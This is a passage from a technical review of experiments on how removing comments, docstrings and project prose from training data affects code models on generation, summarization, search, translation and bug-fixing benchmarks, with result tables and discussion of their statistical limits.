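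Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a general model with 72 billion parameters on about 150 billion more tokens. This stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is often called mid-training. About 50 billion tokens came from code changes, arranged as the steps of finding the right file and editing it, and 20 billion came from selected pull-request commits. The rest was 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent data, repeated four times. They wanted the model to learn "how human developers reason with GitHub issues" and how they write fixes and tests.

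The model's scores rose as the mid-training data grew from 50 to 100 to 150 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning, it resolved 48.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one fix and one test per issue, and 60.4% when it could use 40 tests to choose among 40 fixes. The training had so many ingredients that these scores can't show what the human prose contributed.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model was trained on substantially more pull requests and code reviews than the previous generation. The data pipeline converts each pull request into a problem description, the surrounding code and the edits that solved the problem.

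### What the ablations isolate

Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without README files, or on the same commits with and without their messages. In the closest experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the Python part of their corpus, once with the text of linked issues and once with only the pull requests' own descriptions. They then fine-tuned both versions in the same way.

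| Training on pull requests | SWE-bench Lite (300 issues) | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Python, without linked issues | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| Python, with linked issues | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| All twelve languages, with linked issues | 24.3% | 30.6% |

On the Verified version, the issue text added 2.1 points, or about ten problems out of 500. Some of that gain could be chance. It may also overstate the value of issues for programming in general, because every problem in the test is an issue, and a model that has read many issues has had practice with the format. The format of the code changes had a larger effect. When Zhu and colleagues used standard diffs, which identify changes by line number, the score fell from 27.8% to 24.4%.

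Training on pull requests as a whole added 13 points, but every version in the table that had this training also had the descriptions. An engineer thinking of removing all project prose would need a test with the same code changes but no descriptions or issues. Removing both might lose almost nothing or most of the 13 points. The small effect of the issue text suggests a modest loss, but the descriptions may have already contained most of the same information.

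Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, ran nearly the opposite experiment, keeping the prose and masking the code. Their 18.5 billion tokens came mostly from GitHub issues, pull requests and the question site Stack Overflow. They left out commit messages because they are short and their quality is hard to judge. They continued training existing language models on this text and also trained new models on it alone.

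The existing models improved only slightly at tasks that involve understanding developers' writing, and the gains were mostly inconclusive. Their general language ability stayed about the same. The new models usually did much worse on both. A model trained on a large part of the web therefore seems to need little extra training on issues and pull requests to understand them. This suggests that dropping project prose from an ordinary model's training data may do little harm to its ability to read such text. The results are much less reassuring for a model trained only on technical data, which would lack that general training.

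## Code generation after training without comments

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how comments affect a model's ability to write code. They trained the same language model on Python files with and without comments. The version trained without comments solved almost as many problems as the other version on the first attempt, and somewhat fewer with ten attempts. But the model had already been trained on English and commented code, so the experiment can't show how well a model would write code if it had never seen a comment.

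### Llama 2 with and without comments

Song and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's general language model, on StarCoder's Python files. They made three versions of the files: one without comments, the original, and one with extra comments written by another model. They tested on two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500 in its standard test set).

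| Further training of Llama 2 | Comment density | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.25% | 23.73% | 20.81% | 37.75% |
| Stripped files | 0% | 16.46% | 34.22% | 19.00% | 48.16% |
| Original files | 21.87% | 17.07% | 39.06% | 20.40% | 50.90% |
| Files with added comments | 32.59% | 23.17% | 38.84% | 29.20% | 49.34% |

Training Llama 2 on the stripped files produced most of the improvement that training on the original files did. At pass@10, the gain was about two-thirds as large on HumanEval and about four-fifths as large on MBPP.

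The added comments raised pass@1 considerably on both tests but left pass@10 slightly below the score for the original files. This suggests that the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally but didn't learn to solve many new ones.

### How far to trust the comparison

The pass@1 difference between training on stripped and original files is tiny. On HumanEval it is one problem (27 solved, or 16.46%, versus 28, or 17.07%), and on MBPP it is seven problems out of 500. Two equally good models would typically differ by chance by about 4 points on a test the size of HumanEval and 2.5 points on MBPP, or somewhat less because both attempt the same problems. A real loss of several points could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

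The pass@10 differences (4.8 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP) are more suggestive, because they are larger and in the same direction. The loss on HumanEval amounts to about eight problems. But all these scores come from one training run on each version of the files, and a second run might have given a different gap.

The stripped files were also shorter, at 16.7 billion tokens compared with 20.8 billion for the originals. Song and colleagues report a total training length of 40 billion tokens. If that applies to each run, the model was trained on the stripped files about 2.4 times and on the originals about 1.9 times, so the stripped run included about a quarter more code. If each run instead went through its files once, both included the same code, and the stripped run lacked only the comments.

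A bigger limitation is that Llama 2 had already been pretrained on a far larger corpus, with a lot of English and some commented code. The experiment therefore measures what a model loses when the Python added after pretraining has no comments. A safety researcher who wants to keep language about people out of a model would have to strip comments from the code from the start of pretraining.

The stripping method may have biased the result slightly against the stripped files. Song and colleagues removed comments with regular expressions, which can damage strings that a program needs, and they don't mention checking whether the stripped files still parsed. They probably also removed docstrings, since their comment-writing software treats text in triple quotation marks as a comment.

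The published scores also contain two inconsistencies. For the original files, MBPP pass@5 is 52.45%, higher than the pass@10 of 50.90%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same generated programs, because ten attempts include any success among the first five. The 52.45% may be a misprint for 42.45%, which would fit the 40.10% and 41.20% for the other two versions. In the results table, the 23.17% score for added comments comes from a dataset with all the files and a comment density of 32.59%, but in the discussion it comes from a smaller, filtered dataset with a density of 38.23%. If the discussion is right, some of the improvement may come from leaving out poor files.

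### Adding comments with a model

Song and colleagues generated the extra comments with Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on code. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that GPT-4 had commented. Their software copied each line of code unchanged and let the model write only the comment lines, so it couldn't drop or alter code.

The model could also reject a file by immediately producing an end marker, as it had learned to do for files with little training value, such as those containing only imports. Other rules removed output that was badly formatted or differed too much in length from the original. Of the 12.8 million files, 6.5 million passed. One dataset kept just those files, and the other also included the rejected files in their original form.

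Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with Code Llama and two versions of InternLM2 7B, another open model. The table gives pass@1.

| Model | Further training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | None | 31.10% | 42.80% |
| Code Llama | All files, original comments | 32.32% | 45.00% |
| Code Llama | All files, added comments where possible | 32.32% | 44.20% |
| Code Llama | Filtered files, original comments | 33.54% | 44.80% |
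| Code Llama | Filtered files, added comments | 39.02% | 43.00% |
| InternLM2 base | None | 32.32% | 41.40% |
| InternLM2 base | All files, original comments | 35.98% | 43.00% |
| InternLM2 base | Filtered files, added comments | 40.20% | 43.00% |
| InternLM2 | None | 43.29% | 44.00% |
| InternLM2 | All files, original comments | 42.70% | 42.60% |
| InternLM2 | Filtered files, added comments | 49.39% | 47.80% |

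None of these runs used stripped files, so the only test of removing comments is the one with Llama 2. The two Code Llama runs on filtered files give the cleanest comparison for adding comments, because both used the same programs. With added comments, the model solved nine more HumanEval problems and nine fewer MBPP problems. When Song and colleagues kept all the files, adding comments made no difference on HumanEval.

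The improvement on HumanEval also disappeared after more training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned two of the Code Llama models to follow instructions. The one trained on the original files then scored 66.46% on HumanEval, and the one trained on filtered files with added comments scored 65.85%, one problem fewer. On MBPP, the second model was now ahead, 58.60% to 55.80%. Extra comments therefore seem to help on some tests at some stages of training, but the benefit is far less consistent than it appears from the Llama 2 scores alone.

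Llama 2 may have gained more because Code Llama, a model better at programming, wrote the added comments. Before any of this training, Code Llama scored 31.10% on HumanEval and Llama 2 scored 12.25%. The comments could have passed on some of Code Llama's knowledge, and indirectly some of GPT-4's. The experiment with added comments is therefore weak evidence of how much removing ordinary human comments would hurt performance.

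### SantaCoder's comment filter

Ben Allal and colleagues ran an ablation while developing SantaCoder that filtered training files by their proportion of comments. They reasoned that good code should be well documented, so they kept only files in which the ratio of comment characters to code characters was between 1% and 80%. They set the upper limit because they had found that files above it were of poor quality. The filter removed about 20% of the data by volume, ranging from 13% for Python to 30% for JavaScript. They then trained two identical 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the filtered files and one on all the files, and compared them.

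The filter made little difference. HumanEval scores rose by 0 to 2 points, depending on the language, while MBPP scores fell in some cases, notably for Java. When the models had to fill in a single hidden line of code, exact match rose from 42% to 44% in Python but fell from 64% to 62% in Java and from 61% to 59% in JavaScript. Ben Allal and colleagues nevertheless used the filter for the final SantaCoder.

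SantaCoder's filter removes whole files instead of removing comments from them. Stripping comments from the payment-reminder function in the earlier example would delete the remark about forgetful customers and keep the code. The filter would keep both, but would discard another program that has no comments. Filtering therefore changes which programs a model is trained on and raises the comment density of the corpus. Both models in this ablation were trained on many comments, so their scores don't measure the effect of training without any.

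The ablation provides some evidence that uncommented files have value for training, since replacing them with commented ones helped less than would be expected if they had almost none. They may be useful partly because the model learns the connection between English and code from other files in the corpus.

### Why English matters in these tests

When a docstring comes just before a function's body, a model in training can use it to predict the body better, so the model learns from many such pairs to turn descriptions into code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's report on its early code model Codex, gives the same explanation for Codex's ability to write code from docstrings. Codex was much worse at writing docstrings from code, which reverses the usual order. To get a model that could do this, OpenAI's researchers had to build a separate training set with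 each docstring after its code.

According to Song and colleagues, adding a second stage of training on only English descriptions paired with their code improved the PanGu-Coder model by about 70% compared with a single stage.

HumanEval tests exactly this skill. Its prompts look like this invented one:

```python
def late_fee(days: int) -> int:
    """Charge 2 dollars for each day late, up to 30 dollars.
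    >>> late_fee(4)
    8
    """
```

The model has to write the function body from an English description. MBPP also describes its tasks in English, though in a different layout. Llama 2 could already understand such descriptions before it was trained on stripped Python, which probably explains why its scores fell so little. A model trained from scratch only on stripped code would never have seen a docstring above a function body. If it failed, the score alone wouldn't show whether it couldn't program or couldn't understand the description.

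Comments can also help a model work out a solution as it writes. *Absolute Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained on programming puzzles it set itself sometimes used comments as notes between lines of code. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, giving weaker models correct comments from a stronger model raised pass@1 by an average of 17.2 points. A model that had never read comments presumably could not use them this way.

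Not all strong models need to write comments, however. The same paper measured the comments that 88 models wrote while solving LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Comments made up 71.4% of the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, yet the two models solved 81.5% and 81.0% of the problems. This is evidence only about the comments a model writes, since both models may well have read millions of comments in training.

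### A fair test for a model without English

A test for a model trained on stripped code should specify the task in code. The late-fee problem could become:

```python
assert f(4) == 8
assert f(14) == 28
assert f(16) == 30
assert f(40) == 30

def f(a: int) -> int:
```

The examples come first because most language models generate text from left to right and can use only the text that comes before the function when they start writing it. The function and its argument have uninformative names because `late_fee` and `days` would reveal much of the task in English. The types narrow the possibilities a little. A researcher would score the answer by running the function on other inputs, so that a model couldn't pass by memorizing the four examples.

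Researchers have tried parts of this design. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) describes two reruns of HumanEval, one with only the function's name and parameters and one with every function renamed `foo`. Neither removed all the English, because the first kept the function names and the second kept the docstrings. A signature without a description or examples is also a poor specification, since `f(a: int) -> int` doesn't show that the fee stops at 30 dollars.

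The puzzles in *Absolute Zero* depend less on English. In one type, the model gets pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the function that produced them, which the system then checks on hidden inputs. The function must be named `f`. The model also gets a short message that can describe the function in English, but a researcher could leave that out. In two other types, the model gets a program and has to work out the output for a given input, or find an input that gives a certain output. Those puzzles need hardly any English, but they test whether a model can follow code, not whether it can write it.

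Prompting with examples alone would still be unfair to a model that wasn't used to them. HumanEval's own prompts include example tests in 136 of 164 problems and type declarations in 30. *PanGu-Coder* (2022) reports that removing them made no consistent difference to the scores, so that model seems to have relied mostly on the English descriptions. Examples rarely appeared next to functions in its training data. Stripping makes them rarer still by deleting the ones in docstrings, though tests in separate files survive. A fair comparison would first give both a model trained on stripped code and an ordinary one some practice with the format.

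The experiment would then test the ordinary and stripped models on tasks specified by English descriptions and on tasks specified only by examples. If the stripped model did worse only on the descriptions, it would have lost the connection between English and code but kept its ability to program. Brief fine-tuning on descriptions and code might restore much of that connection. If the stripped model did worse on the examples too, the ordinary model would have learned something about programming itself from comments.

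English is also less important for some realistic tasks than it is for HumanEval. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested seven models on writing whole classes from real projects and found that docstrings in the prompt improved scores by only 1.25% on average. Two models showed statistically significant gains in some conditions, but those gains were negligible. The class and method names may have conveyed most of what the docstrings said. These names are also English, and they are hard to avoid in practical work. For example, a program that skips customers who have died needs a field that marks them as dead, and `deceased` would be much easier for a model to interpret than `x7`.

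### Newer experiments and larger models

No pretraining experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a corpus with the same corpus stripped of its comments. Fujii and colleagues ran 13 ablations on code data, including one that restricted comments to English and Japanese, but they don't appear to have tried removing all comments. *PassSum* (2026) describes a code-summarization model pretrained only on uncommented code. This shows that some developers train this way, but it doesn't show the effect on performance. Song and colleagues cite an older ablation on UniXcoder, a small code model, in which training with comments gave better results.

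Some recent experiments changed comments instead of removing them, or removed them only from fine-tuning data. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) reports better code generation after pretraining on a dataset in which machine-written comments replaced the human ones. Like Song and colleagues' results with added comments, this suggests that comment quality matters, but it doesn't test removal because both versions of the dataset had comments. Fine-tuning studies have tested removal directly. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that training without comments caused no significant loss when the code to be fixed had no comments either. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that altering comments and names generally did less harm than disrupting the structure of code.

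*Absolute Zero* reports a "significant performance drop" after removing all comments and docstrings during reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. In this training, one copy of the model set puzzles and another solved them. The comments sometimes contained hints, and removing them was meant to make the puzzles harder. It may have made some impossible, leaving the solver with nothing to learn from them. This problem is specific to this kind of training and might not arise with a corpus of human code.

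The closest experiment that trained models from scratch replaced names instead of removing comments. *ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters on about 272 billion tokens. In part of the data, up to 90% of the names in a file were replaced with labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_1`. Some of these files appeared next to the originals so that the models learned to translate between the two. The control models were trained on more ordinary code in place of the altered files.

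The models trained on renamed code did better at every size. Averaged over five programming languages, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 5.9% for the smallest model and from 16.7% to 23.6% for the largest. Paul and colleagues think hiding the names forced the models to learn what the code does from its structure. Removing some English from code can therefore improve a model. But these models were also trained on the original names and on 120 billion tokens of English text, documentation, commits and other prose, so the result doesn't support removing English everywhere.

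The same paper gives a reason to be careful with Song and colleagues' result. Paul and colleagues took their finished control models and trained them on 8 billion more tokens of translation between ordinary and renamed code. The largest model's pass@1 rose only to 17.9%, far below the 23.6% reached by the model that had used such data during pretraining. The comparison isn't exact, because the control model saw much less of that data. Still, changing the training data may have a much larger effect from the start than in a short extra stage, which is all that Song and colleagues tested.

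All the models in these pretraining experiments are weak by current standards. After training on the original StarCoder files, Llama 2 7B solved 28 of the 164 HumanEval problems (17%). Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, solved 39.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems, which are generally much harder. Sixteen of the 88 models in *Talking to Itself While Coding* solved at least 80% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

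Stripping might harm a modern model less, because it can learn to connect English with code from tutorials, issues and instruction data. It could also harm it more, since the effect of renaming grew with model size in Paul and colleagues' experiment. If a developer strips the code but keeps the rest of an ordinary corpus, the best guess from the Llama 2 result is a modest loss. That result offers almost no guidance on a model trained only on stripped code, except that such a model would probably do very badly on tasks given in English.

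A direct test wouldn't be expensive for a large laboratory. Each of SantaCoder's ablation runs took 3.1 days on 96 Nvidia V100 processors, already an old design at the time. Two runs of that size, one with comments and one without, would be enough for a first answer.

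## Summarization, search and translation after training without comments

A code summarization model learns to write short English descriptions of functions, with programmers' docstrings as the correct answers. A code search model finds the function that fits an English query, and researchers often use docstrings as training queries. Translating a function between programming languages requires no English, but comments may still help a model recognize that two programs do the same thing.

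The main ablations date from 2020 and 2022 and used models that were tiny by current standards. Removing comments from pretraining hardly lowered the models' summarization scores, probably because the researchers then fine-tuned them on hundreds of thousands of comments.

### Docstrings as answers

A researcher can turn the `days_overdue` function from the billing program into a summarization example by cutting out its docstring and training the model to produce it from the remaining code. The target answer is "Return how many days late the customer is." Removing the docstring from the input is normal practice, because the model could otherwise copy it, and the docstring is kept as the answer. Stripping a corpus deletes the docstring entirely, so the model has no answer to train on.

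Functions paired with descriptions are fairly scarce even without stripping. Many of these experiments use CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions in six programming languages. According to *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026), it has 6.45 million functions, and about a third of them have documentation, ranging from 8% in JavaScript to 68% in PHP. A version without the low-quality descriptions has 908,224 training examples. Stripping would leave no such examples, although many function names would still summarize the function in a word or two.

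### UniXcoder with and without comments

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest ablation, in *UniXcoder*. They pretrained a 12-layer model on English web text for 500,000 steps and on code alone for 200,000. For the last 100,000 steps they used 2.3 million CodeSearchNet functions, each paired with its comment and its syntax tree. The model had to fill in hidden parts of this material, and to write the comment from the code or the code from the comment. For the ablation, Guo and colleagues left out the comments. They use "comment" to mean a function's documentation, so the result mostly concerns docstrings and their equivalents in other languages.

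For the search scores in the table, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives a query 100 points if the right function comes first in the results, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on, then averages the points over all queries. Mean average precision (MAP) is for queries with several right answers and is higher when they are all near the top. F1 combines the share of true matches that a model finds with the share of its reported matches that are true.

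| Task | Score | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing functions in six languages | BLEU | 19.30 | 18.97 |
| Writing Java from a description (CONCODE) | Exact match | 22.60 | 21.45 |
| Completing a line of Python (PY150) | Exact match | 43.12 | 42.18 |
| Completing a line of Java | Exact match | 32.90 | 32.20 |
| Finding code for Bing search queries (CosQA) | MRR | 70.1 | 67.9 |
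| Finding code for its own documentation | MRR | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| The same in Python, with names disguised | MRR | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Finding C and C++ programs that solve the same problem | MAP | 90.52 | 87.05 |
| Telling whether two functions are equivalent | F1 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| Code-to-code search without fine-tuning | MAP | 20.45 | 12.81 |

All ten scores fell, but most fell very little. On CONCODE the drop was 23 problems out of 2,000, and two equally good models would typically differ by about that many. The fact that all ten fell is stronger evidence than any one of the small drops, but it is weaker than ten independent results would be, because the scores come from the same two pretrained models.

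The model without comments, like Song and colleagues' Llama 2, had already been trained on a lot of English, so its scores don't apply to a model trained on none. The ablation still shows fairly clearly that one task depended on comments far more than the others.

### Matching code across programming languages

In code-to-code search, the query is a program, and the model has to find other programs that solve the same problem. Guo and colleagues collected about 51,000 solutions to 4,053 programming problems in Ruby, Python and Java. The model was not fine-tuned for this task. It converted each program into a vector, a list of numbers, and ranked the candidates by how similar their vectors were to the query's.

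| Query language | Language searched | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Ruby | 29.05 | 22.24 |
| Ruby | Python | 26.36 | 15.90 |
| Ruby | Java | 15.16 | 7.50 |
| Python | Ruby | 23.96 | 15.09 |
| Python | Python | 30.15 | 19.88 |
| Python | Java | 15.07 | 6.54 |
| Java | Ruby | 13.61 | 7.84 |
| Java | Python | 14.53 | 7.12 |
| Java | Java | 16.12 | 13.20 |

When the query and the answers were in the same language, the average score fell 27%, from 25.1 to 18.4. When they were in different languages, it fell 45%, from 18.1 to 10.0.

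A model can match two programs in the same language by their shared keywords, library functions and habits of style, but programs in different languages have much less in common on the surface. In one test problem, for example, Alice and Bob take turns picking numbered cards. The Ruby solution keeps running totals called `alice` and `bob`, while the Python solution uses neither name and finds the difference between the scores by alternately adding and subtracting the sorted cards.

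A comment can connect functions written in different programming languages, because programmers describe a function in much the same English whatever language they write it in. If a Python function and a Java function both have the comment "Sort a given list", training a model to predict that comment from either function can lead it to give the two similar vectors. Guo and colleagues therefore call the English description a fulcrum.

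Another version was trained on comments alongside code, but without the task of generating a comment from the code's vector or code from the comment's vector. It scored 18.03, so that task accounts for about 2.4 of the 7.6 points that comments added. Most of the benefit apparently came from having comments next to the code in the other training tasks.

The lack of fine-tuning probably also made the loss larger, because practice with correct answers can teach a model much of what comments would have taught it. In the test with C and C++ programs, the model also had to find programs that solve the same problem, but it was first fine-tuned on 64 other problems with 500 solutions each. Leaving out comments lowered its score by 3.5 points out of 90.5. But the tests also differ in other ways, since the C and C++ test didn't involve matching distant languages.

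### How fine-tuning hides the loss in summarization

Before testing summarization, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the 908,224 filtered examples from CodeSearchNet for up to ten passes. The model pretrained without comments was therefore trained on nearly a million of them before its test. Many were probably among the 2.3 million comments that the ablation had left out, since both sets came from the same collection. The loss of 0.33 BLEU points shows what comments in pretraining add to this fine-tuning. It is almost no evidence about a model that never gets such examples.

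Ruby lost the most, 0.62 points, and had the fewest fine-tuning examples, about 25,000. Java had 165,000 examples and lost only 0.06 points. This is consistent with fine-tuning making up for missing comments, though the other four languages don't follow the pattern closely.

The experiments in *PassSum* are more informative because the pretraining data contained no ordinary English text. The 78-million-parameter model was pretrained on about 700,000 Java methods and 126,000 Python functions without comments. The pretraining tasks were filling in hidden pieces of code, putting parts of the syntax tree back in order, and predicting function names. The model was then fine-tuned on 69,708 commented Java methods or 106,271 commented Python functions.

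| Training | Java, BLEU | Python, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.15 | 33.48 |
| Pretraining on uncommented code, then fine-tuning | 48.01 | 35.14 |

The model in the first row started from random weights. It learned English only from the fine-tuning set, including the names and strings in its code, yet it scored within two points of the pretrained model. These scores can't be compared with UniXcoder's, since the pretrained PassSum model scored only 15.8 on CodeSearchNet's Java functions. When the researchers cut the number of commented examples in steps to a tenth, both models generally did worse, and the one without pretraining lost more. Pretraining on uncommented code therefore helps a model learn more from the same number of comments, but the model still needs them.

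This result is encouraging for developers who want to strip a corpus and still have a model that can summarize code. About 70,000 comments are very few compared with the billions of characters of comments in StarCoder's data, and a developer could choose ones that describe only what the code does. However, the summaries in these tests have at most 30 tokens, and a high BLEU score on such short text doesn't show that a model could explain a complicated program.

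### Function names as substitutes

A function's name often contains part of its summary. *PassSum* opens with the example of a Java method called `boundScroll`, whose comment is "bounds the current scroll if necessary".

*SPT-Code* (2022) pretrains a model without requiring comments. The model receives a function's name and the names of the functions it calls in place of an English description. In one exercise, the model has to produce a function's name from the rest of the function's code.

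Niu and colleagues compared this approach with others. They took fifteen published designs for small code models, retrained all but one on CodeSearchNet at a common size, and fine-tuned each one three times for every task. SPT-Code had the second-best average BLEU score for summarization, 17.9. CodeT5, the one model they hadn't retrained, had the best, 18.2. SPT-Code did slightly better than several models whose pretraining included documentation. It also received the syntax tree, so the names may not fully explain its score.

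Three of the other designs, DeepDebug, T5-learning and CoTexT, are nearly a controlled experiment on documentation, because they share an architecture and a pretraining task, which is to restore hidden stretches of text. DeepDebug was pretrained only on code, T5-learning on code and documentation as separate examples, and CoTexT on each function together with its documentation.

| Task | Code only | Documentation kept separate | Documentation with its code |
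|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, average BLEU for six languages | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Finding code for a description, MRR | 30.7 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Finding equivalent code, MAP | 80.7 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Completing code, exact match | 73.1 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Translating Java to C#, exact match | 63.7 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Translating C# to Java, exact match | 64.1 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

For summarization and for search with English queries, documentation helped mainly when it was paired with the function it described. The same sentences without their code added almost nothing. If this holds more widely, leaving general English in a corpus would not fully make up for stripping the docstrings. However, the differences are small, and part of them could be due to Niu and colleagues keeping some of each design's original training settings.

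The code-only model was the best of the three at translation. This is weak evidence against keeping comments in the training data, and it doesn't suggest that a model needs them to learn translation.

### Translation between programming languages

Niu and colleagues' models learned translation from 10,000 pairs of equivalent Java and C# functions. Comments might matter more to a model trained without such pairs, such as TransCoder, which Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. They trained it on C++, Java and Python code from GitHub, without labeling which functions were equivalent.

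TransCoder first learned to fill in hidden tokens in all three languages, then to restore functions that the researchers had scrambled. Finally, it translated functions into another language and learned to recover the originals from its own imperfect translations. As it got better at translating Python to C++, it produced better practice material for translating C++ to Python, and vice versa.

The method works only if the model treats similar code in different languages as similar from the beginning. Lachaux and colleagues attribute this to "anchor points", tokens that the languages share. These include keywords such as `for` and `if`, digits, mathematical operators, and English words in strings. Comments provide many more. By the same reasoning, English should be easier for a model to connect with French than with Chinese, because English and French share an alphabet and many names.

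To test this, they trained TransCoder with and without comments. They counted a translation as correct if it gave the same results as a reference function on ten test inputs. When the model proposed several translations, one correct translation was enough. Each cell shows the percentage of functions translated correctly, first without comments in training, then with them.

| Translation | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 25 candidates |
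|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 62.2 / 60.9 | 71.6 / 70.7 | 73.6 / 73.4 | 75.3 / 74.8 |
| C++ to Python | 40.8 / 44.5 | 54.0 / 58.3 | 57.9 / 62.0 | 64.6 / 67.2 |
| Java to C++ | 76.8 / 80.9 | 85.6 / 86.9 | 88.4 / 89.3 | 89.1 / 91.6 |
| Java to Python | 46.4 / 35.0 | 58.5 / 60.0 | 62.9 / 64.4 | 66.7 / 68.7 |
| Python to C++ | 34.1 / 32.2 | 46.4 / 44.4 | 50.9 / 49.6 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Python to Java | 33.9 / 24.7 | 46.0 / 44.3 | 50.3 / 51.1 | 56.3 / 56.1 |

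Lachaux and colleagues conclude that comments helped in three directions (C++ to Python, Java to C++, and Java to Python) and made no significant difference in the other three, and they kept comments in their final model. Their conclusion fits the results with five or more candidates, although the gains are modest. Each direction has 463 to 481 test functions, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of 2 or 3 points.

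With a single candidate, the description is wrong for Java to Python, where the model trained without comments scored 11.4 points higher. It also scored 9.2 points higher for Python to Java. These are the largest differences in the table. The table's scores with comments match those the paper gives elsewhere for the final model, so this reading of the columns is correct.

They may still have little to do with comments. In those two directions, 17.7% and 15.0% of the final model's single translations ran out of time, usually because of an infinite loop, compared with at most 2.1% in the other four directions. The final model seems to have been particularly weak at translating between Java and Python, though this weakness mostly disappeared when it could offer more candidates. A second model trained with comments might not have had it. Averaged over all six directions, the model without comments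 was 2.7 points ahead with one candidate, and the model with comments was 1.2 points ahead with 25.

Comments seem to have made little difference to translation overall. The anchor points that remain after stripping, including the English in strings, were apparently enough.

### Larger and newer models

No ablation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well a large model summarizes, searches or translates code after pretraining without comments. Developers have mostly been adding English to code instead. The training data in *Mellum2 Technical Report* includes code with added summaries and translations between programming languages. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* reports that a model pretrained on machine-written comments got better at summarization, and the researchers judged those comments better than the human ones. If they are right, comparing a model's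 summaries with human comments by BLEU score may penalize some good summaries.

*Inside Out* provides the closest recent evidence on large models. It examines three 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the code it was reading contained comments. They then gave each model the same code with ten different instructions and measured the strength of this "comment" signal. In twelve comparisons, one for each model and each of four categories of comment, summarization produced the strongest signal five times and completion produced the weakest six times.

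This fits the idea that a model uses what it learned from comments when it summarizes code. But a request to describe code in English may resemble a comment closely enough to trigger the classifier even if the model doesn't need that knowledge.

The researchers also suppressed the signal while the models translated commented Java programs into Python. All three models then did better, but only by one to four programs out of 43. Strengthening the signal in uncommented programs helped two of the models and hurt the third. Like the TransCoder results, these are inconclusive.

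A large model whose training data lacked only code comments would probably still summarize code well, because it could learn from tutorials. A model trained only on stripped code would have to learn summarization from examples added later, as the model in *PassSum* did.

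## Comments in fine-tuning data and in the model's input

Developers can also leave comments in the pretraining corpus and delete them later, either from the fine-tuning data or from the code they give to a finished model. Fine-tuning on stripped code seems to barely reduce performance if the model will work on code without comments. If the model will work on code with accurate comments, fine-tuning on commented code can help it use them much better than fine-tuning on stripped code. However, the largest measured gain came from comments that partly revealed the answer.

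Nearly all the models in these experiments, like Song and colleagues' Llama 2, had already been trained on English, commented code or both, so the results don't apply to a model trained on stripped code from the start.

### Repairing Java methods

In automated bug fixing, a model gets a faulty function and has to return a corrected one. Researchers often strip comments from the training data for this task, a practice that goes back to a widely used dataset by Tufano and colleagues. Their early neural network also needed placeholders instead of names.

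To test the habit of stripping comments, *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* uses 116,372 Java methods that programmers fixed on GitHub between 2011 and 2017, each in a faulty and a corrected version. It uses 93,098 of them for fine-tuning, 11,637 for testing, and the rest to decide when to stop training.

Only about a fifth of the methods had comments, and many of those comments were useless, such as "Argh!!! This method is WRONG!" The researchers therefore deleted all the existing comments and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write five one-sentence comments for each method. These covered what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what must be true before or after it runs. Two of the researchers checked the comments for 400 methods and gave them a median accuracy rating of 4 out of 5.

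They then fine-tuned two small models, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), once with the new comments and once without any. They tested each version on methods with and without comments. The scores are exact match:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | Stripped code | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Commented code | 2.78% | 9.80% |
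| DeepSeek-Coder | Stripped code | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Commented code | 5.09% | 12.77% |

When the test methods had no comments, both models did better after fine-tuning on stripped code, by 0.48 points or about 56 methods. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers consider it negligible. They suggest that the models fine-tuned on commented code had learned to rely on information in the comments.

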